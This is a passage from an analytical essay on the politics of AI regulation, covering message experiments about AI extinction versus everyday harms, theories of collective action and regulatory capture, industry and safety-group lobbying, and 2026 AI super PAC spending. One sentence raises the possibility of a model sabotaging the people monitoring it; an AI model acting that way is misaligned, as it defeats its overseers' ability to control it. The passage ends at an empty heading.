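The essay does not explain how the Lab built the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab set the most effective harm to 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on extinction, and the index ranks the harms without showing how much their effects differed. For example, the scores would be 100 and 14 if reading about environmental damage had raised average willingness to act by one point on a ten-point scale and reading about extinction had raised it by 0.14 points. They would be the same if the increases had been 0.1 and 0.014 points, a difference too small for any campaign to notice.

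The index may also combine several measures. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to record people's intentions, whether they signed a petition and whether they joined a campaigning group. It also planned to split participants in each country into eight groups. If it kept that number, each group in the British trial had about 430 people, enough to detect fairly modest differences between harms.

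By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is high compared with the 3% in the three-country experiment, but it covers all participants, and the petition was about AI regulation in general. It shows that many British adults will sign once they have spent some time reading about what AI might do. The essay doesn't report signing rates by group, so it doesn't show whether messages about environmental damage produce more signatures than messages about extinction. The essay is also secondhand and not always exact. It gives the third barrier in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as the need for a hero or a victim, which is not what Trippenbach and colleagues wrote.

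Although they used different methods, the British trial and the American message test both ranked extinction last. Jobs ranked first in the American test but scored only 58 in Britain, where environmental damage came first by a wide margin. The American test did not include environmental damage.

The kind of worry may matter as much as the amount. According to the essay, anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action. People were also more likely to act on current harms and on harms to others they felt responsible for. Anger requires someone to blame, and a company that raises a town's electricity bills is easier to blame than a future machine. But the Lab could not assign anger at random, and people who anger easily may also be more likely to act anyway.

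The same essay contrasts two real-world campaigns. About 300 people joined a London march against AI risk in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. *One year of PauseAI UK* also describes the march as a joint event with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on AI's existing harms, and says the two groups were there in equal numbers, so the march was not only about extinction.

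### Two months later, and with a rival message

Most of these researchers questioned people soon after showing them a message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any particular policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have noticed if the full 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement had lasted, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government also came between the two surveys, and such news may have made people forget a fictitious speech. The result fits earlier research showing that the effects of campaign messages fade.

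Their balanced statement is the closest any of these tests comes to testing a warning against an opposing argument. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. If the two effects simply add up, hearing both arguments should raise demand by 4.1 points, and the balanced statement raised it by 4.0. The match is partly luck, given the margins of error, but it suggests that an opposing argument weakens a warning without cancelling it. In a real campaign, people would hear the two sides at different times, and the industry's message could come last.

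Neither Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines nor the 18 American messages faced a reply from an opponent. The American messages competed only with other warnings about AI. A message about jobs might do worse if an opponent promises new jobs, and a message about extinction might do worse still if an opponent calls it science fiction, but these studies tested neither possibility.

### Which harm to put first

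People who want to lead with immediate, concrete harms argue that politicians respond to voters who act, and that voters act on what affects their lives. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says government policy will not change unless campaigners build grassroots power. She argues in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that AI must resonate as an issue "affecting people's material lives". AI Now wants to address those harms for their own sake. Trippenbach and colleagues also see leading with them as a way to create demand for rules that would reduce the larger risks.

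That second argument depends on rules that protect children from harmful chatbots also helping to control the most powerful models. The LessWrong essay says that testing, incident reporting, transparency and independent oversight would do both, though it describes this overlap as its least proven claim. Its example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a public outcry over harmful content that a teenager, Molly Russell, had seen before she died. The Act went well beyond that kind of content, and ministers have kept adding to it.

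Campaigners who lead with extinction doubt that their cause overlaps enough with concerns about everyday harms. Residents who object to a data centre's demands on the power grid may be satisfied if the developer builds its own power station, and parents who worry about chatbots may be satisfied with age checks. A company could agree to both and still train a system it can't control, perhaps without releasing it to the public. Even where both causes call for testing, checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm does not show whether a model would sabotage the people monitoring it. A campaign that wins rules on everyday harms might also let politicians feel that they have dealt with AI.

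If campaigners who fear extinction talk about water bills, opponents can find out what they said elsewhere and accuse them of using local people. The Oxford experiment suggests that credibility matters for persuading people of the risk from AI. If campaigners lead with extinction instead, someone who is angry about deepfakes but thinks extinction is far-fetched may not join.

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did not reliably reduce people's estimates of present harms, so both sides can take some comfort. But extinction-first campaigners also need to know whether months of talk about jobs and children would make people less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of extinction headlines, so their results don't settle this.

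The best practical case for leading with extinction comes from a different audience, British parliamentarians. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs them one at a time about extinction risk and asks them to support binding regulation in public. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 had signed the group's statement by May 2026, after about sixteen months of outreach. The statement describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. Signing is a public act by someone with a vote in Parliament, but it doesn't commit them to any particular bill.

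Nobody randomly assigned some of those parliamentarians to a briefing about a nearer harm, such as to jobs or children, so how many would have signed after one is unknown. But legislators in a private meeting have time to ask questions, and their job includes considering remote dangers to the country. Neither was true of the British adults in Social Change Lab's trial. Extinction may therefore be a reasonable opening topic for a small number of officials but a poor one for a mass campaign.

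## Why organised interests do well when few voters are watching

A campaign aimed at officials, like ControlAI's in Britain, has to persuade only a few hundred people. Companies and trade bodies can run the same kind of campaign, and most have had more practice. People organise more easily when each of them has a lot at stake. On an issue that few voters follow, politicians also rely on whoever brings expertise and asks for a meeting. Companies lose much of this advantage when voters start paying attention. The evidence for this theory is reasonably good, though most of it comes from issues other than AI.

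### Olson's logic of collective action

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained how a small group can beat a much larger one that has more to gain in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten firms $10 million each and be worth $2 to each of 100 million people. The rule would leave the country $100 million better off overall.

| | Ten firms | 100 million people |
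|---|---|---|
| Stake for each member | lose $10 million | gain $2 |
| Stake for the whole group | lose $100 million | gain $200 million |
| Each member's share of a $1 million campaign | $100,000 | 1 cent |
| That share as a percentage of the member's stake | 1% | 0.5% |

In theory the public's campaign would cost less, but someone would have to collect a cent from each of 100 million people. Mailing them all an appeal at 50 cents a letter would cost $50 million, and if one person in a hundred sent back the full $2, it would raise $2 million. Email makes asking almost free, but it gives people no more reason to contribute.

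The ten firms can arrange their campaign in a conference call, and one firm might even pay for all of it. If a $1 million campaign cut the chance of the rule passing by 20 percentage points, it would save each firm $2 million on average (20% of $10 million). The firm that paid would therefore gain $1 million on average, even if the other nine gave nothing.

A member of the public who spends an hour writing to Congress gives up more than $2 worth of time, and the letter will almost certainly not change the outcome. If the rule passes, people who did nothing get their $2 too, which economists call free riding. The legislator therefore hears from ten firms and hardly anyone else. Voting the rule down costs each constituent $2, but few of them will ever find out, so the legislator probably loses no votes.

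Higher stakes alone don't solve this. Someone who thinks AI might kill their family has far more than $2 to lose, but one more letter is still unlikely to change the outcome, and a law that prevented the disaster would also protect people who never wrote one.

Olson's theory predicts fewer campaign groups than exist. Millions of people pay to belong to environmental organisations, for example. Olson's answer was that large groups attract members with benefits that only members get, such as insurance or a journal, but this fits unions and professional bodies better than it fits Greenpeace. The political scientist Jack Walker found another explanation in 1983. Many American citizens' groups had started with money from foundations, rich individuals or the government, so they didn't have to collect small sums from many people. A few donors can pay for an AI campaign in the same way. The group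 they fund is then also an organised interest, and its view of what the public needs may differ from the public's.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies into four types by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. Olson's example is one of the four. The table applies these types to AI.

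| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | *Interest-group politics.* Both sides organise, as publishers and AI companies do over copyright. | *Entrepreneurial politics.* Those who would pay organise, and someone has to speak for everyone else, as with compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models. |
| **Many people pay** | *Client politics.* Those who would benefit lobby and few people object, as with a tax break for data centres. | *Majoritarian politics.* Neither side has much reason to organise, so parties and public opinion count for more, as with retraining open to every worker. |

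The invented safety rule belongs under entrepreneurial politics, where Olson's logic suggests that nothing should ever pass. Wilson argues that such laws do pass when a skilled campaigner or politician, often helped by a scandal, makes the public care for a while. The usual example is Ralph Nader, whose campaign for safer cars benefited greatly when it emerged that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him.

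People respond to the costs and benefits they see, so each side has a reason to redescribe them. An AI company facing a rule that applies to five firms will say the rule threatens everyone's jobs or the country's lead over China. Its opponents will look for people who bear a visible cost. Opponents of data centres, for example, can point to the neighbours, who also have a reason to organise.

AI companies also won't be the only experienced lobbyists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, financial services, law and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten. Lawyers who wanted to stop chatbots from giving legal advice would be a small group with a lot at stake, and they could present a ban that protects their income as a consumer safety measure.

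### Quiet politics

Olson and Wilson explain who organises, and *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, explains when organising works. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Workers and managers can lose their jobs as a result, but voters seldom follow the rules that govern takeovers. Parties and legislatures mostly left the subject alone, which let organised managers make the rules.

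Culpepper attributes managers' success when few voters are watching to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, and gives much less weight to campaign donations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, adds that reporters defer to managers' expertise too. A legislator with a small staff has to decide on a technical question that no voter will ask about. The company's specialists can explain it, supply figures and suggest wording. A reporter who wants to check the story may well call the same specialists. Opponents might have a good case, but they have nobody who can answer a detailed question by the next morning.

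Once voters care, the decision tends to move from specialists to party leaders, who give expertise less weight when siding with the experts might lose them seats. Culpepper's contrasting case is executive pay, which many voters feel strongly about and on which managers' advice looks self-serving. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarises the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

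That line treats salience as a cause of business power, but salience could also be partly a result of that power. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, which introduces a set of articles on Culpepper's idea, argues that no policy area is quiet by nature, because people construct its salience. If an industry persuades a government to send a dispute to an expert committee, journalists may lose interest. A researcher who studies the dispute later would then find low salience and a satisfied industry, both of which resulted from the industry's power.

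### Regulatory capture, lobbying and honest advice

Regulatory capture occurs when those a policy is meant to govern use their influence to steer it away from the public interest and towards their own. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A licensing rule, for instance, can keep new competitors out. Stigler advised researchers to work out a law's purpose by looking at who gains and who loses from it.

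Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that inferring capture from who benefits makes it far too easy to find, because almost every regulation leaves somebody better off. They also criticise the field's favourite piece of evidence, an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to share the railways' views. The letter records only Olney's expectation and doesn't show how the commission later acted.

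Their own test has three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
3. show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and legislators raise the threshold after meeting a developer. If the developer's engineers correctly pointed out that the lower threshold would cover harmless weather models, they gave honest expert advice, even though it saved their employer money. If the developer had asked for a higher threshold and the legislators had refused, that would have been ordinary lobbying. To call the increase capture, a critic would have to explain which models the law ought to cover,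 and show that the new threshold leaves some of them out and that the developer's pressure was a large part of the reason.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding and notes that even Carpenter and Moss doubt that any case meets it without controversy. They suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, comes closest. At a panel that The Regulatory Review reported, the law professor Sidney Shapiro argued for a less demanding standard. He said that if an agency often adopts rules that favour the companies it regulates, that at least supports an inference of capture. Such a pattern seems a sensible reason to investigate, especially since companies rarely put their intentions in writing as Olney did.

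Capture also varies in strength. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse than it could be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing the agency. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. People who want no rules for AI often cite the risk of capture, but only strong capture supports that position, because a weakly captured rule should be improved rather than scrapped.

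### How AI companies influence policy

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely in AI because innovation is rapid, companies know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, one of them a group interview, in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways to exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

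| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | funding laboratories that depend on company computing power |
| Information management | 9 | withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | officials' wish to be close to famous technology executives |
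| Media capture | 7 | paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting press events |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel, which fits Culpepper's account. But the interviews took place before AI companies and investors began funding large super PACs, so their answers might be different now.

Stigler's followers expect big companies to seek strict rules that keep out smaller rivals. Most of the experts worried instead about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Most also did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody who then worked for a developer of such models, so the industry's own account is missing. The counts also reflect only the channels that experts notice, and experts can notice a dinner more easily than a gradual change in a regulator's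 outlook.

At least in public, AI companies don't seem to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

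Businesses may leave some of the work of citing sources to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms. A company can also impress a regulator with its own data without citing any sources. And if companies get what they want in private meetings, they have less need to write a well-referenced public comment. Tran and colleagues measured the evidence commenters supplied but did not test whether it changed the rules. They cite earlier research which found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

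Short comments from individuals had little chance of affecting the results. The researchers were studying evidence, so they removed 10,452 comments with little substance, about 80% of them from individuals. Thousands of people had taken an interest and sent a paragraph or so, but officials looking for data and suggested wording would have found little to use in these comments.

### Do organised interests actually win?

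The best-known test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and among those at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also recorded how many of 43 powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed the change, and whether it became policy within four years.

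The coefficients below show how strongly each group's preferences predicted adoption. A coefficient of 0.5 means that moving from the lowest to the highest support on the scale raised the chance of adoption by 50 percentage points.

| Preferences of | Each tested alone | All three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

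Average citizens seemed to get the policies they wanted, but their influence almost vanished when Gilens and Page controlled for the preferences of economic elites and organised interest groups. When they split the interest groups by type, business groups had a coefficient of 0.43 and mass-membership groups 0.24. All these preferences together explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed.

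Most of the criticism concerns the comparison between the rich and the middle class. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. The two groups' levels of support had a correlation of 0.94. Such a high correlation makes it hard to estimate each group's separate influence, so Branham and colleagues looked only at the 185 proposals on which the two majorities disagreed.

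| | Became policy | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich against | 20 | 58 | 78 |
| Rich in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 | 107 |

The rich won 98 of these disputes (40 proposals adopted and 58 blocked) and the middle won 87 (20 adopted and 67 blocked), a difference that could easily be chance. But the rich did better at getting new policies adopted, with 37% of their proposals succeeding, compared with 26% for the middle. Two thirds of all 185 proposals failed, so an industry that is happy without regulation has an advantage even if it doesn't lobby.

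Enns likewise found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people can get the policies they want without influencing them, if they happen to agree with those who have influence. Bashir (2015) challenged the statistics, arguing in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the original test badly underestimates the influence of middle-income citizens. Gilens and Page answered that the simulated data behind this claim did not resemble theirs.

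For AI, the result for interest groups matters more, and these critics mostly left it alone. Someone at the 90th percentile of income earns about as much as a successful dentist and has no more access to a Senate office than anyone else. A bigger problem is that the data include only proposals that pollsters asked about. The theory of quiet politics predicts that business does best on questions pollsters would not ask about, such as the wording of an exemption. Both sides have therefore been studying the more visible issues, where organised interests should be weakest.

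Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) tests the effect of visibility more directly. Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to find issues since the 1950s on which business was united, and found that business generally lost in Congress on these issues unless the public was on its side. The issues that unite business, such as taxes, pollution and liability for faulty products, also get the most press coverage and divide the parties most clearly, so voters can see what their representatives are doing. Unity didn't cause the defeats, and a single company asking for a narrow exemption probably does better because few voters notice.

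Smith also found that business gained most when it helped change what the public believed, for instance by working with think tanks. Changing beliefs takes time, so an industry has a reason to start before an issue becomes prominent.

### Outside groups can get attention too

When an issue gets little public attention, legislators may be open to anyone who offers help, including groups without money. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this on AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly sent each office one of three messages: a story (such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error), factual information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank.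 The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34%, so the two worked about equally well. These are relative increases, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Schiff and Schiff reported in a later article that emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, regardless of party.

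So a think tank that few legislators had heard of could get some of them to look at its material by sending an email. The researchers measured clicks and webinar attendance, not votes, so their results don't show that the emails could change a law. The experiment also didn't include competing emails from industry groups. Legislatures with more staff responded more, which suggests that those most in need of independent advice are the hardest to reach. Legislators also have more email competing for their attention now. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, state legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in 2026.

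The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a danger in this openness. When lawmakers know little about a new technology, it argues, campaigners can persuade them to concentrate on its harms, and industry lobbyists can then shape the resulting rules to serve their own interests. The argument draws on the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, named after the illegal alcohol sellers and preachers who both supported bans on legal sales. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the public would be better off if the campaigners had not got involved, because companies can lobby for weak rules, or for none, without their help.

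### Which AI decisions are likely to stay quiet

Voters usually pay attention to only part of an issue. If AI became a leading election issue, many people would form a view on whether companies should have to test their models for dangerous abilities. Very few would follow the argument over which test to use, who may carry it out and what score counts as a failure. The theory predicts that public opinion will have more effect on whether a law passes, and organised interests more effect on these details.

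Technical standards are the clearest case. A law may require developers to follow "recognised standards" and leave a standards body to write them, which can take years of committee meetings. Companies can pay engineers to attend every meeting. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed expected industry to have more resources for this work, and one suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing it down.

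Definitions in a law can matter just as much. Suppose a bill covers every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and twelve models qualify. If a late amendment multiplies the threshold by ten, perhaps only two still do. Either way, newspapers will report that the legislature has passed an AI safety law. The interviewees said companies tried to raise the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act and widen its exemption for open-source models. They also described efforts to move duties from the companies that build general-purpose models to the businesses that use them.

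Enforcement gets even less attention, since it begins after most reporters have stopped covering the issue. One interviewee recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said that regulators sometimes let technology companies break old rules for up to ten years because the regulators didn't understand what was happening. An AI regulator with a strong law but only six technical staff could easily end up in the same position.

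Comparing the first drafts of AI bills with their final texts would test this theory. Provisions simple enough for a headline, such as age checks for chatbots, should stay close to public opinion, while thresholds, exemptions and start dates should move towards what companies asked for. If the details move towards public opinion just as often, either the theory is wrong about AI or campaigners have got voters to pay attention to the details.

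Safety organisations might also win while few voters are watching. Expertise and access count for more than votes in quiet politics, and companies don't have all the expertise. A safety organisation that can send two good engineers to a standards committee for three years may have more effect on the test the committee adopts than a petition with a million signatures. But it will need funding to pay them, and companies on the same committee can send twenty.

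## Who organised around AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Companies and trade bodies supplied most of the lobbyists who worked on AI policy between 2023 and 2026, and they did best on decisions that few voters followed. AI safety groups had fewer people but some very rich donors. They also did best out of public view, by placing advisers in Washington, briefing British parliamentarians and helping to pass laws in California and New York. Neither side got much for the money it spent on the 2026 elections. Most of the voters who mobilised were trying to stop data centres, and in November they won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

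### Companies in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

The European Union's AI Act was the first big target of the industry's lobbying. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system, *Time* reported the following year. In November 2023, with the law nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral, a French AI company with a former digital minister among its advisers, had argued against binding rules. The final law kept binding duties for these models, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but partly exempted open-source models.

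The companies failed to stop the rules but got some of the details they wanted, roughly as the theory of quiet politics predicts. European voters probably had little influence on either result, since few of them can have known about the argument over general-purpose models.

In California, companies stopped a bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns that it was too broad and would stifle innovation.

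Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both claimed public support. Supporters' polls found large majorities in favour, while a California Chamber of Commerce poll, which described the bill as creating a new regulatory agency, found more people against it than for it. Results that depend so heavily on the description suggest that many respondents had no real opinion of the bill, and a governor takes little political risk in going against such responses. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

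OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted 158 organisations lobbying the US federal government on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The counts include any organisation that mentions AI in its disclosures, such as a hospital group asking about medical software, and lobbyists have to report their subject but not which side they took. The figures are therefore good evidence that more organisations wanted something from Congress, but they don't reliably show what it was.

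British records have a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in 2025, agreeing to explore uses of their models in public services. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, but usually describe what each meeting was about in only a few words. Even if the lists showed that ministers met AI companies far more often than critics, or the reverse, they would not show whether a meeting about investment had also changed a safety rule.

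### Safety groups and their donors

AI safety groups got round Olson's collective-action problem by finding a few donors who could pay for everyone. Their most important funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was supporting the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and paid their salaries. Offices with small staffs were thus getting free specialists in a complicated new subject. Critics objected that the foundation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its funding decisions favoured work on distant dangers over the harm AI was already doing.

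The same network helped to shape a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Politico reported that RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, helped to draft the order. Winning over officials is quick, but their successors may disagree, and President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Hardly any voters would have noticed the clause or missed it after it was revoked.

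ControlAI's campaign in Britain also depends on officials. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the party then put off the bill. ControlAI was partly reminding the governing party of its own promise. The signatures may have made the subject respectable in Parliament, but a government with a large majority could still ignore them without much political damage.

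### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted to avoid fifty different sets of rules, and for a few weeks the ban seemed likely to become law. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it.

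Once people read the ban, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety campaigners, musicians and AI safety groups objected. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass it, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The opposition to the ban came from governors and attorneys general who stood to lose powers, and from organised groups that senators already knew, rather than from a revolt by voters. AI was nowhere near the top of any list of public concerns that summer. But attention had spread from a few specialists to a much larger group of politicians, which was enough to defeat the ban. The Senate was also less united than the vote made it look. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban's supporters had nothing to gain from publicly voting for it and losing,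 and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put at risk some federal broadband money for states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had built the administration's hands-off approach, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*.

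A president cannot repeal a state law, so states continued to legislate on AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest developers, later the same month. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia publicly defied the administration, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his June race for the state Senate. The order gave companies some of what Congress had twice refused them, but politicians like Fiefia could campaign against it.

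### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

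Leading the Future told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The following June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put Leading the Future's total at more than $75 million. The larger figure includes affiliated nonprofits, while the smaller one appears to come from federal election filings, which would leave out most of the nonprofits' money.

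Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Such a condition has limited force, because if Anthropic's gift pays for a nonprofit's research and advocacy, it frees other donors' money for campaigning.

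The industry and safety networks have rival donors but agree on some policies. According to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted, both support some guardrails, including protection for children online, and they differ most over whether federal law should override state laws. By late June 2026, groups that wanted more regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by groups that wanted less, Rogelberg reported from Transformer's figures.

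Much of the money behind Public First's campaign for stricter AI rules came from a company that those rules would govern, which makes it hard to separate the industry from its critics.

### What the advertisements were about

Many of the advertisements were not about AI. Before the Texas primaries in March, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement's closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won the nomination. In the Illinois Democratic primaries the same month, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs mostly promised voters opposition to Trump and support for liberal policies, and mentioned their own industries only occasionally, according to Fortune (2026).

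People who spend this much on elections test their messages, and these spenders evidently concluded that AI was a poor way to win votes. That fits the salience polls. In one by Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg cites, AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Their choice of message also limits how much the spending can have affected public opinion. The Gober advertisement told voters nothing about AI regulation, so it can't have given them a first impression of it.

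The spending itself did become an issue. Fortune described the tech money in Illinois as a lightning rod, and opponents of the industry could tell a simple story about rich outsiders buying seats. Leading the Future may well have raised the salience of AI more by paying for advertisements than through their content.

### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District. Leading the Future made him its main target. Estimates of the spending on his race differ. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan reports more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, while Rogelberg reports $8 million against and $19 million for, apparently because she includes other safety groups.

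Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, so the industry's most expensive campaign ended with the nomination of someone who wanted much the same rules as Bores. Lasher told the AI companies that night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." According to an article that Encode AI reposted, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

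The attacks may have helped Bores, but nobody can separate the effect of sympathy for him from that of at least $15 million of friendly advertising, which would lift most little-known candidates. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, also holds that he gained support after the attacks. Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting him.

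Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the money was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator in Ohio or Colorado who is thinking of writing an AI bill may remember that Bores faced $8 million in attack advertisements after writing his, and it doesn't matter much whether the advertisements worked. This kind of influence suits a little-noticed issue, because a bill that nobody introduces gets no coverage. It is also very hard to measure. State legislators still introduced many AI bills in 2026, so any deterrence was far from complete, but some of those bills might have been tougher without the spending.

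### The November elections

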